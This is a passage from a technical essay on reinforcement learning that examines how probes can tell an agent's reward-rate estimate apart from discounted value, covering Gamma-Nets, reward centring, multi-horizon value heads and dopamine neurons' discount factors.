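The simplest approach is to train one agent at γ = 0.9 and another at γ = 0.99, but separately trained networks usually develop different internal codes, so we shouldn't expect a probe trained on one to work on the other. Fitting a new probe to each agent doesn't help, because one probe would learn to divide value by 10 and the other by 100, which hides the difference we want to measure.

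A researcher can still compare how well probes predict the reward rate at different discount factors. If agents trained on the three-state loops represent only value, a reward-rate probe has an R² of 0.26 at γ = 0.5, 0.93 at γ = 0.9 and 0.9993 at γ = 0.99. If they represent the reward rate, the probe can score close to 1 at all three. However, a probe could also score high at γ = 0.5 by combining value with traces of recent rewards.

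Separate agents also learn different policies, and some learn much better than others. *Enrichment-Oriented Virtual Screening of Perovskite Solar Cells through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared γ = 0 with γ = 0.99 for three algorithms, keeping all other settings the same. After 819,200 steps, the agents with γ = 0 had improved substantially, while those with γ = 0.99 still earned about as much as a random policy. Each algorithm was run only once with each γ, so this is weak evidence about which discount factor suits the task, but anyone probing these agents would still be comparing a trained policy with a nearly random one.

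*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that larger discount factors helped an agent plan over long horizons but made its learning less stable. The agent's task was to adjust the settings of a search algorithm.

### A network that takes the discount factor as an input

A single network can learn values for many discount factors if it receives γ as an input along with the state. Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2019), in *Gamma-Nets*, train such a network by choosing several discount factors after each step and computing a temporal-difference error for each one:

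δₖ = R + γₖV(S′, γₖ) − V(S, γₖ).

The network then learns from all these errors together. The choice of discount factors matters because the horizon grows quickly near γ = 1. Only 9% of draws have a horizon above 10 steps if γ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.99, compared with about 91% if the horizon is drawn uniformly between 1 and 100 steps. In their main experiments, Sherstan and colleagues drew half the discount factors each way and always included the two extremes.

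These experiments used Atari games and kept the policy fixed. For Centipede, the researchers first trained an agent to play, then recorded its rewards and the activity of a late layer in its network. A second network received this activity together with γ and learned to predict discounted value. To check its predictions, they ran 1,000 episodes from each of 269 saved game states and averaged the discounted returns for each state. The network could predict value over horizons from 1 to 100 steps, though slightly less accurately than networks trained for one horizon each.

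This design is close to what a reward-rate test needs. One policy generated all the data, so the true reward rate is the same for every γ. A researcher could feed the same recording through the network twice, changing only γ, from 0.9 to 0.99.

But the probe has to read a layer that γ can affect. The recorded activity comes from a part of the network that never receives γ, so a probe trained on that activity would give the same readings in both runs, even if the probe relied on value.

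Layers that do receive γ may hold scaled value. Values at long horizons are larger and tend to dominate training, so Sherstan and colleagues considered having the network learn scaled value, (1−γ)V, and dividing its output by 1−γ. They instead let it output ordinary value and scaled down the training errors. Its hidden layers could still compute something like scaled value and multiply it by the horizon near the output, especially since the network received the horizon as well as γ. If a hidden layer's readings stay constant as γ changes, this is therefore weaker evidence for a reward-rate estimate than it would be if we knew the layer held ordinary value.

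Some configurations in their parameter searches had the lowest squared error but always output the mean of the expected returns, which in a continuing task would be the offset. To rule out such networks, they also required predicted and actual returns to correlate positively across game states. A reward-rate study would need the same check, because a network that has learned only the offset can't show differences in value between states.

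A probe can also exploit the γ input. In the four conditions above, a linear probe for reward rate has an R² of 0.13 if it uses value alone and 0.60 if it also uses γ. A nonlinear probe can recover the rate exactly by multiplying value by 1−γ. The researcher should therefore train the probe at one discount factor and wait until the test to change γ.

### Changing the discount factor during an agent's life

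In an ordinary agent, γ appears only in the learning rule, so changing it has no effect once the weights are frozen. The agent has to keep learning after the change, and its values take time to adjust.

In the one-state task with a reward of 1 per step, the value estimate of a critic with a step size of 0.1 has to rise from 10 to 100 when γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. The estimate reaches only 18.6 after 100 steps and 66.9 after 1,000, and it takes about 4,500 steps to come within 1 of 100. When γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the same critic's estimate comes within 1 of 10 after about 450 steps.

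The slow climb can be useful because it produces many different values at the same reward rate. But learning also changes the rest of the network, and a probe's reading may shift simply because the network now encodes the same information differently. A second probe for something that doesn't depend on γ, such as the agent's position, would help detect this.

*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which describes agents that adjust their own discount factor, γ, during training, warns that value estimates can become out of date. A network that estimates value well at γ = 0 may estimate it poorly once γ has moved to 1. The paper proposes giving γ as an input to both the value network and the policy network. This helps the value estimates adjust to changes in γ, but it also lets the agent's behaviour depend on γ.

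Some agents use a different discount factor in each state. In *AdaGamma* (2026), a small separate network sets γ for every state within fixed limits. With no single γ, average value no longer equals the reward rate times 1/(1−γ). Suppose one step of the three-state loop has a discount factor of 0.5 and the other two have 0.9. The reward rate is 1 whichever step has the low factor. But the average value is 3.28 if that step is from C to A, just before the reward, and 4.55 if it is from A to B.

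### When the policy changes too

The main problem with this manipulation is that γ can change the policy and with it the true reward rate. Schneckenreither's agent, for example, settles for the printer loop's rate of 1 instead of the mail loop's 2 if γ is below about 0.803. At the point of choice, the printer loop is worth 5γ⁴/(1−γ⁵) and the mail loop 20γ⁹/(1−γ¹⁰). Because 1−γ¹⁰ equals (1−γ⁵)(1+γ⁵), the mail loop is worth more when

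4γ⁵ > 1 + γ⁵, or γ⁵ > ⅓.

Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 are both above this threshold, so the agent would choose the mail loop with either. But if both loops took ten times as many steps and gave ten times as much reward, the condition would become γ⁵⁰ > ⅓, which raises the threshold to 0.978. The agent would then choose the other loop at γ = 0.9, with a reward rate of 1 and an offset of 10, and the mail loop at γ = 0.99, with a rate of 2 and an offset of 200.

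Value and reward rate now rise together, so the manipulation restores the correlation it was meant to break. A genuine reward-rate signal would double, and a researcher who assumed that the true rate was still 1 could mistake the increase for evidence that the probe relies on value.

Naik and colleagues' 2019 paper on discounting describes a critical discount factor for each environment, above which the same policy is always best and also maximises the reward rate. A perfectly trained agent could therefore keep its policy when its discount factor changes between two values above the critical one. However, the critical value depends on the environment's dynamics, which are usually unknown, and most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

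A safer approach is to evaluate one fixed policy under several discount factors, as Sherstan and colleagues did. The researcher trains an agent at one γ, freezes its policy, and then trains a new critic for several values of γ on the same recorded experience. Because this critic is a new network, the results may not apply to the original agent. To study the agent itself, the researcher could give γ as an input to the agent's critic, but not to its policy, from the start of training. The policy would always learn from the critic's values at one discount factor.

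### How reward centring separates the two quantities

An agent that uses reward centring keeps an estimate of its reward rate, ρ̂, and a separate table or network for centred value. After each step, it subtracts ρ̂ from the reward and uses the result to compute the temporal-difference error:

δ = (R − ρ̂) + γh(S′) − h(S).

The agent then adds αδ to its centred value for the state it just left. In the simplest version, ρ̂ is a running average of reward. In the value-based version, the agent adds a fixed fraction of αδ to ρ̂.

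In the three-state loop at γ = 0.99, ρ̂ settles at 1 in the simple version if its step size is small, and the centred values settle at 1.007 in A, −1.003 in B and −0.003 in C. The agent gets a reward of 3 on the step from A to B. Subtracting ρ̂ leaves 2, so the error is 2 + 0.99 × (−1.003) − 1.007, which is zero apart from rounding.

This separation makes it much easier to change γ. Naik and colleagues' work on reward centring notes that the agent can estimate ordinary value at a new discount factor γ′ by adding ρ̂/(1−γ′) to its old centred value. The loop's centred value in A is 1.070 at γ = 0.9, so the estimate for γ′ = 0.99 is 101.070, close to the true value of 101.007. An ordinary critic would start from its old value of 11.07 and have to learn the remaining difference of about 90.

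The tenfold prediction therefore doesn't apply to the output of a centred critic. Nor does the stored rate always stay exactly the same. If the agent visits all n combinations of state and action equally often, the value-based version settles at

ρ̂ = ρ × ηn/(1−γ+ηn),

where η is the fraction used to adjust ρ̂. In the loop, n is 3. With η = 0.1, ρ̂ is 0.75 at γ = 0.9 and 0.97 at γ = 0.99, although the true rate is 1. The critic keeps the rest of the offset, 2.5 and 3.2 respectively, instead of 10 and 100. So a stored rate estimate can rise by almost a third when γ changes, which is still far from a factor of ten.

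### Learned values in a queuing task

Naik and colleagues tested value-based centring in the Access-Control Queuing task. Jobs with four levels of priority arrive at a set of servers, and the agent accepts or rejects each one. It gets a larger reward for accepting a higher-priority job and nothing for rejecting a job. They trained the agents with Q-learning, which learns a value for each action in each state. Each setting had 50 runs of 80,000 steps. The table shows the magnitude of the best action's learned value in states from the last tenth of training. The third column is the second multiplied by 1−γ.

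| Discount factor | Value without centring | Scaled value without centring | Value with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.78 | 2.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 12.95 | 2.59 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 26.57 | 2.66 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 | 267.91 | 2.68 | 0.42 |
| 0.999 | 1,434.47 | 1.43 | 0.51 |

Without centring, value rises by a factor of 10.1 when γ increases from 0.9 to 0.99, almost exactly as predicted. It rises by a factor of only 5.4 when γ increases from 0.99 to 0.999, so a trained critic may not reach its theoretical offset.

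Incomplete learning is one possible reason, though the experiment didn't test this. The estimates started at zero, needed to reach about 2,680, and got 54% of the way. In the one-state task, the amount of training that takes a critic 54% of the way at γ = 0.999 would take it 99.95% of the way at γ = 0.99, which fits both results.

A worse policy could also have contributed, since Naik and colleagues found that Q-learning without centring performed worse when γ was close to 1. It would explain the whole shortfall only if the reward rate were about 46% lower at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.99. The learned values alone can't show how much each reason contributed. Researchers running a probing study should therefore compare the probe's readings with the critic's actual output as well as with the theoretical offset.

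### Effects on deep agents

*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* measured how the reward rate itself changes with γ. The experimenters trained four common algorithms on 15 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of 3 million steps for each combination of algorithm and task, and measured the final reward rate relative to that of a random policy. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered this relative rate in 53 of the 60 combinations, although not all the differences were statistically significant.

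Some of the largest drops came in a task where a humanoid robot has to move forward as fast as possible and the environment resets when it is about to fall. The table shows the change in reward rate when γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999.

| Algorithm | Without centring | With value-based centring |
|---|---|---|
| DDPG | −75% | −3% |
| TD3 | −53% | −13% |
| SAC | −68% | −9% |
| PPO | −42% | −7% |

A few agents did better with the higher discount factor. In a swimming task without resets, the reward rates of TD3 and SAC rose by about 700%, but none of the algorithms performed reasonably well in most runs of that task, so these increases are weak evidence about typical behaviour.

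Centring also increased the reward that agents collected during training, by an average of 51% for DDPG, 22% for TD3, 158% for SAC and 9% for PPO. Without the swimming task, the average for SAC falls to 7%. Centred agents could still do worse with a high discount factor. In a task with a four-legged robot and no resets, raising γ to 0.999 lowered the reward rate by 66% for centred TD3 agents and 41% for centred SAC agents.

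These changes are large enough to invalidate a test that assumes a constant reward rate. If a researcher lets the policy change with γ, she has to measure the reward rate at each discount factor and use those measurements as the probe's targets.

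## Calculating the reward rate from two or more discount factors

Some networks have several value heads, which are outputs that each estimate value for one discount factor. If a network estimates value at both γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, we can calculate the reward rate from the two estimates, even if the network never calculates it.

### Two heads

Write H for the horizon, 1/(1−γ). In a stationary context, value is ρH plus the centred value h. For two discount factors γ₁ < γ₂ and the same policy, subtracting one value from the other gives

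V₂(s) − V₁(s) = ρ(H₂ − H₁) + h₂(s) − h₁(s).

Both centred values approach the differential value as γ approaches 1, so they nearly cancel if both discount factors are high enough. Dropping them leaves

ρ ≈ (V₂(s) − V₁(s)) / (H₂ − H₁).

In state A of the three-state loop, the value is 11.070 at γ = 0.9 and 101.007 at γ = 0.99. Dividing the difference, 89.937, by 100 − 10 = 90 gives an estimated reward rate of 0.9993, while the true rate is 1. The table compares this estimate with the usual one from a single head, (1−γ)V, which Hong and Tewari use to treat an average-reward problem as a discounted one.

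| State | One head (γ = 0.99) | Two heads (γ = 0.9 and 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| A (reward comes next) | 1.0101 | 0.9993 |
| B (reward has just come) | 0.9900 | 1.0003 |
| C | 1.0000 | 1.0004 |

The largest error falls from 0.010 to 0.0007.

We can then recover centred value by subtracting the estimated offset. In state A this gives 11.070 − 9.993 = 1.077 at γ = 0.9, and 101.007 − 99.930 = 1.077 at γ = 0.99. The two answers always agree because the method draws a straight line through two points on a plot of value against horizon, where the slope is the estimated reward rate and the intercept is the estimated centred value. In B and C the intercepts are −1.037 and −0.041. The true centred values of A, B and C at γ = 0.99 are 1.007, −1.003 and −0.003. The estimates are off by up to 0.07 because the horizon of 100 multiplies any error in the rate.

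A result from Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021), in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors*, helps explain why the subtraction works. In its simplest form, it says that

V₂(s) − V₁(s) = (γ₂ − γ₁) E[V₂(S₁) + γ₁V₂(S₂) + γ₁²V₂(S₃) + …],

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the states one, two and three steps later. Dividing by H₂ − H₁ turns the right-hand side into a weighted average of (1−γ₂)V₂ over upcoming states. The two-head estimate is therefore the one-head estimate averaged over roughly the next H₁ steps. With H₁ = 10, the agent goes around the three-state loop about three times in that period, so the high and low values mostly cancel.

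They don't cancel in the 100-state loop, where ten steps cover only a tenth of a lap. With the same two heads and a true rate of 1, the two-head estimate ranges from 0.64 to 1.30 over a lap, only a little better than the one-head estimate's range of 0.58 to 1.58. The lower discount factor needs a horizon at least comparable to the time it takes for the starting state's influence to fade.

Tang and colleagues developed their expansion for a different purpose, to estimate value at a high discount factor from value at a lower one. Repeatedly substituting the formula above into itself gives a series that contains only V₁. On average, each term is (γ₂−γ₁)/(1−γ₁) times the one before. From γ = 0.9 to 0.99 this ratio is 0.9, so the average value in the loop is the sum 10 + 9 + 8.1 + …, which takes 44 terms to come within 1% of 100. The series also requires values in future states, whereas the two-head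 formula uses only those in the current state.

### Adding a third head

To see what a third head adds, multiply the Laurent series for value by 1−γ:

(1−γ)V(s) = ρ + v(s)(1−γ) + c(s)(1−γ)² + d(s)(1−γ)³ + …

Here v is the differential value, and c and d are numbers that depend on the state. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) derives the first two terms from a Taylor expansion around γ = 1. If we plot scaled value against 1−γ, the reward rate is the height of the curve at zero. We can't use a head with γ = 1, because value is infinite there unless the reward rate is zero, but we can extrapolate from heads with γ close to 1.

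With a single head, the estimate of the reward rate is the height of the curve at that head's discount factor, which has an error of about v(1−γ). Two heads give two points on the curve, and the two-head formula extends the straight line through them to 1−γ = 0. This removes the v term and leaves an error of about −c(1−γ₁)(1−γ₂). In state A, c is ⅔, so the predicted error is −0.00067, close to the actual −0.00070.

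Three heads define a parabola, which also removes the c term. The estimate is

ρ ≈ a₁(1−γ₁)V₁ + a₂(1−γ₂)V₂ + a₃(1−γ₃)V₃,

where each weight aᵢ is the product of (1−γⱼ)/(γᵢ−γⱼ) over the other two heads j. For γ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the weights are 0.053, −0.222 and 1.170. They add up to 1, and the estimates are 1.00007 in A, 1.00001 in B and 0.99992 in C. The largest error is now 0.00008, about a ninth of the two-head error.

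Dewanto and Gallagher write the full series in powers of (1−γ)/γ. It has infinitely many terms, and each additional head can remove one more term. This technique is called Richardson extrapolation. *A Multi-Step Richardson-Romberg Extrapolation Method For Stochastic Approximation* (2014) applies it to algorithms that search for a solution using random samples.

### Noise, close heads and unfinished learning

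These estimates are so accurate because they use exact values. Learned values have errors, and subtraction removes only some of them. If both heads are too high by the same amount, the error cancels in the reward rate and ends up in the centred value. If both are too high by 1%, the estimated rate is also 1% too high. Independent errors don't cancel either, and they matter most when the discount factors are close together.

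Suppose each head has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1% of its offset. The table shows the effect of this noise in the three-state loop when the higher discount factor is 0.99 and the lower one varies.

| Lower discount factor | Largest error without noise | Noise in estimated rate | Noise in estimated centred value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0043 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.0007 | 0.011 | 0.16 |
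| 0.98 | 0.00014 | 0.022 | 1.4 |
| 0.989 | 0.00007 | 0.149 | 14 |

Raising the lower discount factor from 0.9 to 0.989 reduces the systematic error tenfold but makes the noise in the rate about 13 times as large. The noise in centred value grows even faster, because it is proportional to 1/(γ₂−γ₁). In the last row this noise is 14, while the true centred values are between about −1 and 1.

Value heads with close discount factors are also nearly collinear, and the method relies on the small difference between their values. If we pool the two three-state loops with reward rates of 1 and 2, the values at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 have a correlation of 0.97 and a variance inflation factor of about 18. At γ = 0.98 and 0.99, the correlation is 0.9997 and the factor is about 1,500.

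A third head amplifies the noise further if its discount factor lies between two that are already close. With γ = 0.98, 0.985 and 0.99, the weights on the three heads' scaled values are 3, −8 and 6, which turn 1% noise in each head into about 10% noise in the rate. With the widely spaced factors 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99, the same noise in each head produces only 1.2% noise in the rate. Tang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a ten-state environment, where they used values at γ = 0.2 to estimate values at γ = 0.8. Every extra term in their series reduced the error when the values were calculated exactly, but with sampled values the error fell at first and then rose slightly. The best number of terms was smaller when the values were noisier.

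Recovering each future reward is even harder than recovering the rate. Reinke (2018), in *The Gamma-Ensemble*, considers calculating each reward from values at many discount factors. In principle, inverting a matrix recovers n expected rewards from n heads, provided all heads follow the same policy. But small errors in the values become large errors in the rewards. In his test, the calculation went badly wrong for sequences of 30 steps, and also when there were five fewer heads than steps.

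Long-horizon heads can also be inaccurate because they learn slowly. In the one-state task with a reward of 1 per step, two heads that start at zero and learn with a step size of 0.1 reach 10.0 (γ = 0.9) and 63.2 (γ = 0.99) after 1,000 updates. The two-head estimate is then 0.59, slightly worse than the 0.63 from the longer head alone. The shorter head has finished learning, so subtracting its full offset from the longer head's incomplete one lowers the estimate further.

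Naik and colleagues tested reward centring on a queuing task, and the uncentred values learned there give a rough example. For γ = 0.9 and 0.99, the formula gives a reward rate of (267.91 − 26.57)/90 = 2.68. For γ = 0.99 and 0.999 it gives 1.30, while the value at γ = 0.999 alone gives 1.43. The drop from 2.68 to 1.30 could again come from incomplete learning or from a worse policy at γ = 0.999.

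### Using the heads as control variables

A researcher can also use the heads as controls in a regression. A unit in the network that seems to track the reward rate may actually be tracking value. Including value at γ = 0.5 as a second predictor helps to rule out the possibility that the unit's activity reflects the expectation of a reward in the next step or two. This hardly affects the precision of the rate's coefficient, because value at γ = 0.5 correlates only moderately with the rate.

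However, controlling for low-γ value doesn't rule out long-horizon value as the explanation. To do that, she needs to control for the longer-horizon heads, which in stationary data leave almost nothing for the reward rate to explain. The table shows the reward rate's variance inflation factor in the two loops, with different heads as controls.

| Heads used as controls | Variance inflation factor of the reward rate |
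|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 1.3 |
| γ = 0.99 | about 1,500 |
| γ = 0.9 and 0.99 | at least 400,000 |
| γ = 0.8, 0.9 and 0.99 | infinite |

The last entry is infinite because a weighted sum of three heads can give the exact rate in a three-state loop. The weights are 0.00856 on the value at γ = 0.8, −0.02007 at 0.9 and 0.01158 at 0.99. They differ slightly from the extrapolation weights because they are specific to this loop, and a regression would find them without a formula.

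The span of the heads is the set of all signals that can be written as a weighted sum of the heads plus a constant. A researcher looking for a separate estimate of reward rate should first predict the candidate signal from all the heads, then check whether a running average of reward explains any of what is left over. This requires data in which the running average lies outside the span.

The countdown to an announced change separates the reward rate from a single discounted value, but not from a combination of two. Suppose the reward per step is constant within each context and will rise from 1 to 2 in 69 steps. The value at γ = 0.99 is already 150, but the value at γ = 0.9 is 10.007, because its horizon is too short for the change to matter. Multiplying the value at γ = 0.9 by 0.1 therefore gives the current rate almost exactly, so a linear combination of the two values can still reproduce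 the rate. The same is true for a deadline 69 steps away.

Lucky streaks work better, because they change a running average but not the values of an agent that is certain of its context and has frozen weights. If each step gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, a running average with a step size of 0.01 fluctuates around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.07, while the output of every head stays constant.

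If the candidate signal follows such an average with added noise of 0.1, as in the earlier tests, its correlation with the average is about 0.58. About 21 independent readings are enough to detect this correlation with 80% power. Readings need to be a few hundred steps apart to be nearly independent, so the test takes roughly 6,000 steps.

The signal might only reflect the latest rewards. To rule this out, the researcher should also check whether rewards from 50 or 100 steps ago still affect it, and repeat the test on an untrained copy of the network.

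### When a probe finds a rate that the agent doesn't use

If the heads read directly from a shared layer, a linear probe on that layer is guaranteed to find the reward rate about as well as the formulas do. Each head is a weighted sum of the layer's activity z plus a constant:

Vᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ.

Any weighted sum of heads is therefore also a weighted sum of the entries of z. For the two-head estimate, the weights are (w₂ − w₁)/(H₂ − H₁). A probe can learn these weights from data even if no other part of the network subtracts one value from another.

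In the two three-state loops, a probe on a layer that supports accurate heads at γ = 0.9 and 0.99 can therefore predict reward rate with an R² of at least 0.999997. With three accurate heads, it can reach an R² of exactly 1. The guarantee is weaker if each head has its own hidden layers, because the shared layer then needn't contain the values in linear form. A probe could also recover reward rate from discounted values in recordings from animals, since *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* reports that dopamine neurons in mice have a range of discount time constants.

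A nonlinear probe can do something similar in tasks with a single reward at a goal. If a fixed path leads to a reward r after n steps, value is rγⁿ⁻¹, and Reinke shows that values at two discount factors determine both numbers:

n = 1 + (log V₁ − log V₂)/(log γ₁ − log γ₂), r = V₁/γ₁ⁿ⁻¹.

For a reward of 20 after ten steps, the values are 7.75 at γ = 0.9 and 18.27 at γ = 0.99. From these two values, the formula gives n = 10 and r = 20, or 2 per step. Reinke's agents do this calculation to choose between policies, so they estimate the rate. A probe would get the same information from a network that has the same two heads but doesn't do the calculation.

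Other agents store the relevant quantities separately. *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Reinke, 2020) describes agents that learn values at several discount factors and use separate update rules to learn the expected total reward and the expected number of steps. Schneckenreither's agent has two discount factors and a separate variable for the reward rate, which it subtracts from each reward before updating either set of values. For the better action in his left-or-right example, these values are 0.493 at γ = 0.999 and 0.555 at γ = 0.8. The two-head formula would give −0.00006 instead of the true rate of 1, because subtracting the reward rate removes the offset from the values.

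For an ordinary network with several heads, a probe's score is not enough evidence. A signal that follows lucky streaks while every head stays constant would show that the network has information about past reward outside the span of the heads, but not that the agent uses it. To test whether it does, the researcher has to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes.

A forager is a good subject because a higher estimated reward rate should make it leave a patch sooner. The researcher can shift the activity along the part of the probe's direction that is orthogonal to every head's weights, which leaves all the value outputs unchanged. If the agent then leaves sooner, those outputs can't explain the change. If the probe is only a weighted sum of heads, its direction has no such orthogonal part.

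The agent might still use the reward rate without storing it separately, if the part of the network that chooses actions combines the heads as the formula does. Two other shifts could test this. Adding 1 to the head at γ = 0.9 and 10 to the head at γ = 0.99 raises the calculated reward rate by 0.1 and doesn't change the calculated centred value. Adding 1 to both heads raises only the centred value. If the forager leaves sooner only after the first shift, its policy probably depends on the combination that gives the reward rate. If neither shift has any effect, the rate that the probe found may play no part in the decision to leave.

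## Networks and brains that use many discount factors

A researcher can calculate a reward rate from several value estimates only if they are for the same policy and have well-separated discount factors. Several artificial agents learn values for many discount factors at once, and recordings suggest that dopamine neurons do something similar.

### Value heads in deep networks

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues introduced a deep network with a value head for each of ten discount factors. They wanted an agent that discounts hyperbolically, as people and animals often seem to, and built on a 2009 model by Kurth-Nelson and Redish in which many simple learners, each with its own discount factor, vote on what to do. In the deep network, the heads share the layers that process observations, and each head adds only one layer of weights.

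The heads' values can approximate hyperbolic value because

∫₀¹ γ^(κt) dγ = 1/(1+κt).

With κ = 1 and a reward two steps away, the integral averages γ² over discount factors from 0 to 1 and gives ⅓, the hyperbolic weight for that delay. A weighted sum over a limited number of heads approximates the integral, and changing the weights produces other discount curves. The hyperbolic weights are all positive, whereas the two-head formula for reward rate subtracts one value from another.

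Fedus and colleagues first tested this in a task where the agent chooses one of several paths. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end, but every step carries a risk of death that varies between episodes and that the agent can't observe. The combined heads estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried.

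They then added the heads to Rainbow, a strong agent for Atari games. In a random sample of 19 games, the agent that acted on hyperbolic values scored higher than Rainbow in 14. A second version learned the same ten heads but acted only on the one with the longest horizon, and did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to come mostly from learning the extra predictions, which also train the shared layers, rather than from hyperbolic discounting.

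Over the 60 games, the second version scored higher than Rainbow in 39, lower in 18 and the same in 3. Some differences were very large. In Seaquest it scored about 65,000 and Rainbow scored 11,800, but in Private Eye it scored 900 and Rainbow scored 21,600. Each game had only three runs, so the results for single games are uncertain.

*Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, which is mainly about dopamine neurons, describes a similar network for a simulated lunar landing task. The network has 25 extra heads with discount factors evenly spaced from 0.6 to 0.99, and the agent chooses actions using a head with γ = 0.99. The experimenters compared each head's estimates with the rewards the agent went on to collect, discounted at 0.99. Heads with short horizons ranked states more accurately near the landing site, while heads with long horizons were more accurate far from it.

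### Agents that adjust their horizon

Two papers from 2026 describe agents that change how much weight they give each head. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) presents an agent that learns ten value tables, nine with horizons that double from 2 to 512 steps and one without discounting. A small gating network weights each table according to the state, and the agent acts on the weighted sum.

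The agent learned three grid-world tasks in turn, for 4,000 episodes each. In the first, it had to collect 40 items worth 1 each. In the second, it had to reach a goal worth 40 while avoiding lava. The third had a jackpot worth 36, which disappeared after a time limit, and eight small rewards worth 0.5 each. Agents with a single discount factor did best with horizons of 16 to 32 steps in the first task, 32 to 512 in the second and 128 in the third.

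Over ten runs, the adaptive agent's total reward per episode stayed between 36 and 40. It always learned to collect the jackpot, but often missed some of the small rewards. In the third task, the gating network favoured a suitable horizon in four runs and a worse one in five others, so the agent could perform well without finding the best single horizon.

*Q(γ_H)* (Albelaihi and Altahhan, 2026) weights the heads by a fixed rule instead of a learned gate. For each action, the agent averages the highest and lowest values that any head assigns to it. It converts these averages into action probabilities and measures their entropy, which is high when the actions look about equally good. High entropy shifts weight from the heads with long horizons to those with short ones, and low entropy does the reverse.

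They tested a version with linear value estimates and five heads on eight tasks. In Mountain Car, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent averaged 204 steps per episode, compared with 217 for the best method with one discount factor. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part arm, the averages were 193 and 197. In each of the other six tasks, at least one method with a single discount factor did better, although the experimenters had chosen the discount factor for each of these single-factor methods after seeing the results.

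Giving the same five heads equal weights in Mountain Car raised the average to 217 steps, so the entropy rule helped beyond the effect of having several heads. A deep version with three heads on shared layers collected 7.0% more reward in Mountain Car and 8.5% more in Acrobot than a standard deep agent. Only the Mountain Car difference was statistically significant.

### How well the heads could separate rate from value

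The spacing of the heads' discount factors determines how accurately a researcher could recover both reward rate and centred value. Fedus and colleagues' formula, with the settings they list for Atari, gives non-zero discount factors from about 0.97 to about 0.99. Values at the two ends of this range have a variance inflation factor of about 360 when pooled over the two three-state loops with reward rates of 1 and 2.

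The table shows the two-head formula applied to each agent's shortest and longest horizons, leaving out heads with no discounting or with γ = 0. As before, I assume a reward rate of 1 and independent noise in each head equal to 1% of its offset. The true centred values in the loop with this reward rate range from about −1 to 1.

| Agent | Horizons (steps) | Noise in estimated rate | Noise in estimated centred value |
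|---|---|---|---|
| Fedus and colleagues | 33 and 100 | 0.016 | 0.71 |
| Lunar landing network | 2.5 and 100 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| Samiei and colleagues | 2 and 512 | 0.010 | 0.03 |
| Albelaihi and Altahhan, linear | 3.3 and 100 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| Albelaihi and Altahhan, deep | 10 and 100 | 0.011 | 0.16 |

All five ranges are wide enough to estimate the rate, but Fedus and colleagues' heads are too close together to also recover centred value reliably. Very short horizons are a problem too, because centred value at γ = 0.5, a 2-step horizon, is not yet close to its limit. In the loop, pairing a 2-step with a 512-step horizon gives centred values off by up to 0.4 even without noise. Samiei and colleagues' agent has enough heads for a researcher to choose a better pair.

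The Rainbow heads also can't predict a value above 10, because each one assigns probabilities to 51 possible returns, the largest of which is 10. If an agent gets a reward of 0.2 per step, its value should be 6.7 at γ = 0.97 and 20 at γ = 0.99. The second head can't go above 10, so the formula gives a reward rate of at most 0.05 instead of 0.2. The heads also convert their outputs into probabilities before averaging. Because this step is nonlinear, a linear probe on the shared layer isn't guaranteed to find the reward rate, but it would be if each head were a simple weighted sum.

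The heads must also learn values for the same policy. Samiei and colleagues' tables meet this condition because they all learn the value of the agent's actual behaviour. In Albelaihi and Altahhan's agent, each head learns the value of acting on its own estimates, so the policies can differ. In Schneckenreither's example with the printer and mail loops, a head with γ = 0.8 would rank the printer loop higher, which has a reward rate of 1, and a head with γ = 0.9 would rank the mail loop higher, which has a rate of 2. Their offsets would be 5 and 20, and the two-head formula would give a rate of 3, which is higher than either loop's. The other Q-learning networks have the same problem if each head bootstraps from its own best action.

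Even with suitable heads, the tasks in these two 2026 papers would reveal little about reward rate. Acrobot gives −1 at every step until the agent succeeds, so the reward per step never varies. In the grid worlds, rewards run out as the agent collects them, so no episode has a stable rate.

A probe could also decode the reward rate from the weights on the heads. Samiei and colleagues found that longer horizons worked better when rewards were scarcer or more spread out. Suppose a gate learns this and uses a 32-step horizon when the reward rate is 1 and a 16-step horizon when it is 2. The agent's combined value is then about 32 in both contexts, but a probe could still identify the richer one from the weights.

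The entropy rule can have the opposite effect. With two actions whose average values differ by 0.5, the linear agent's confidence, which is one minus the normalised entropy, is 0.47. Doubling every reward doubles the difference and raises confidence to 0.87, which shifts weight to longer horizons. Albelaihi and Altahhan acknowledge this sensitivity to reward scale as a limitation.

### Discount factors of single dopamine neurons

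Researchers have to infer the brain's discount factors from neural activity. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, eight mice were trained on four odours, each predicting water after a different delay (0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds). The researchers recorded from identified dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area and analysed the 50 that met their criteria for firing rate and quality of fit.

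Dopamine neurons usually respond more strongly to a cue for an earlier reward. How quickly a neuron's response declines with delay gives an estimate of its discount factor. In one example neuron, the estimate was 0.72 per second, so under the exponential model its response to an odour that signals reward after 3.75 seconds should be 36% of its response to one that signals reward after 0.6 seconds. In another neuron, the estimate was 0.34 per second, so the response should be only 3% as large.

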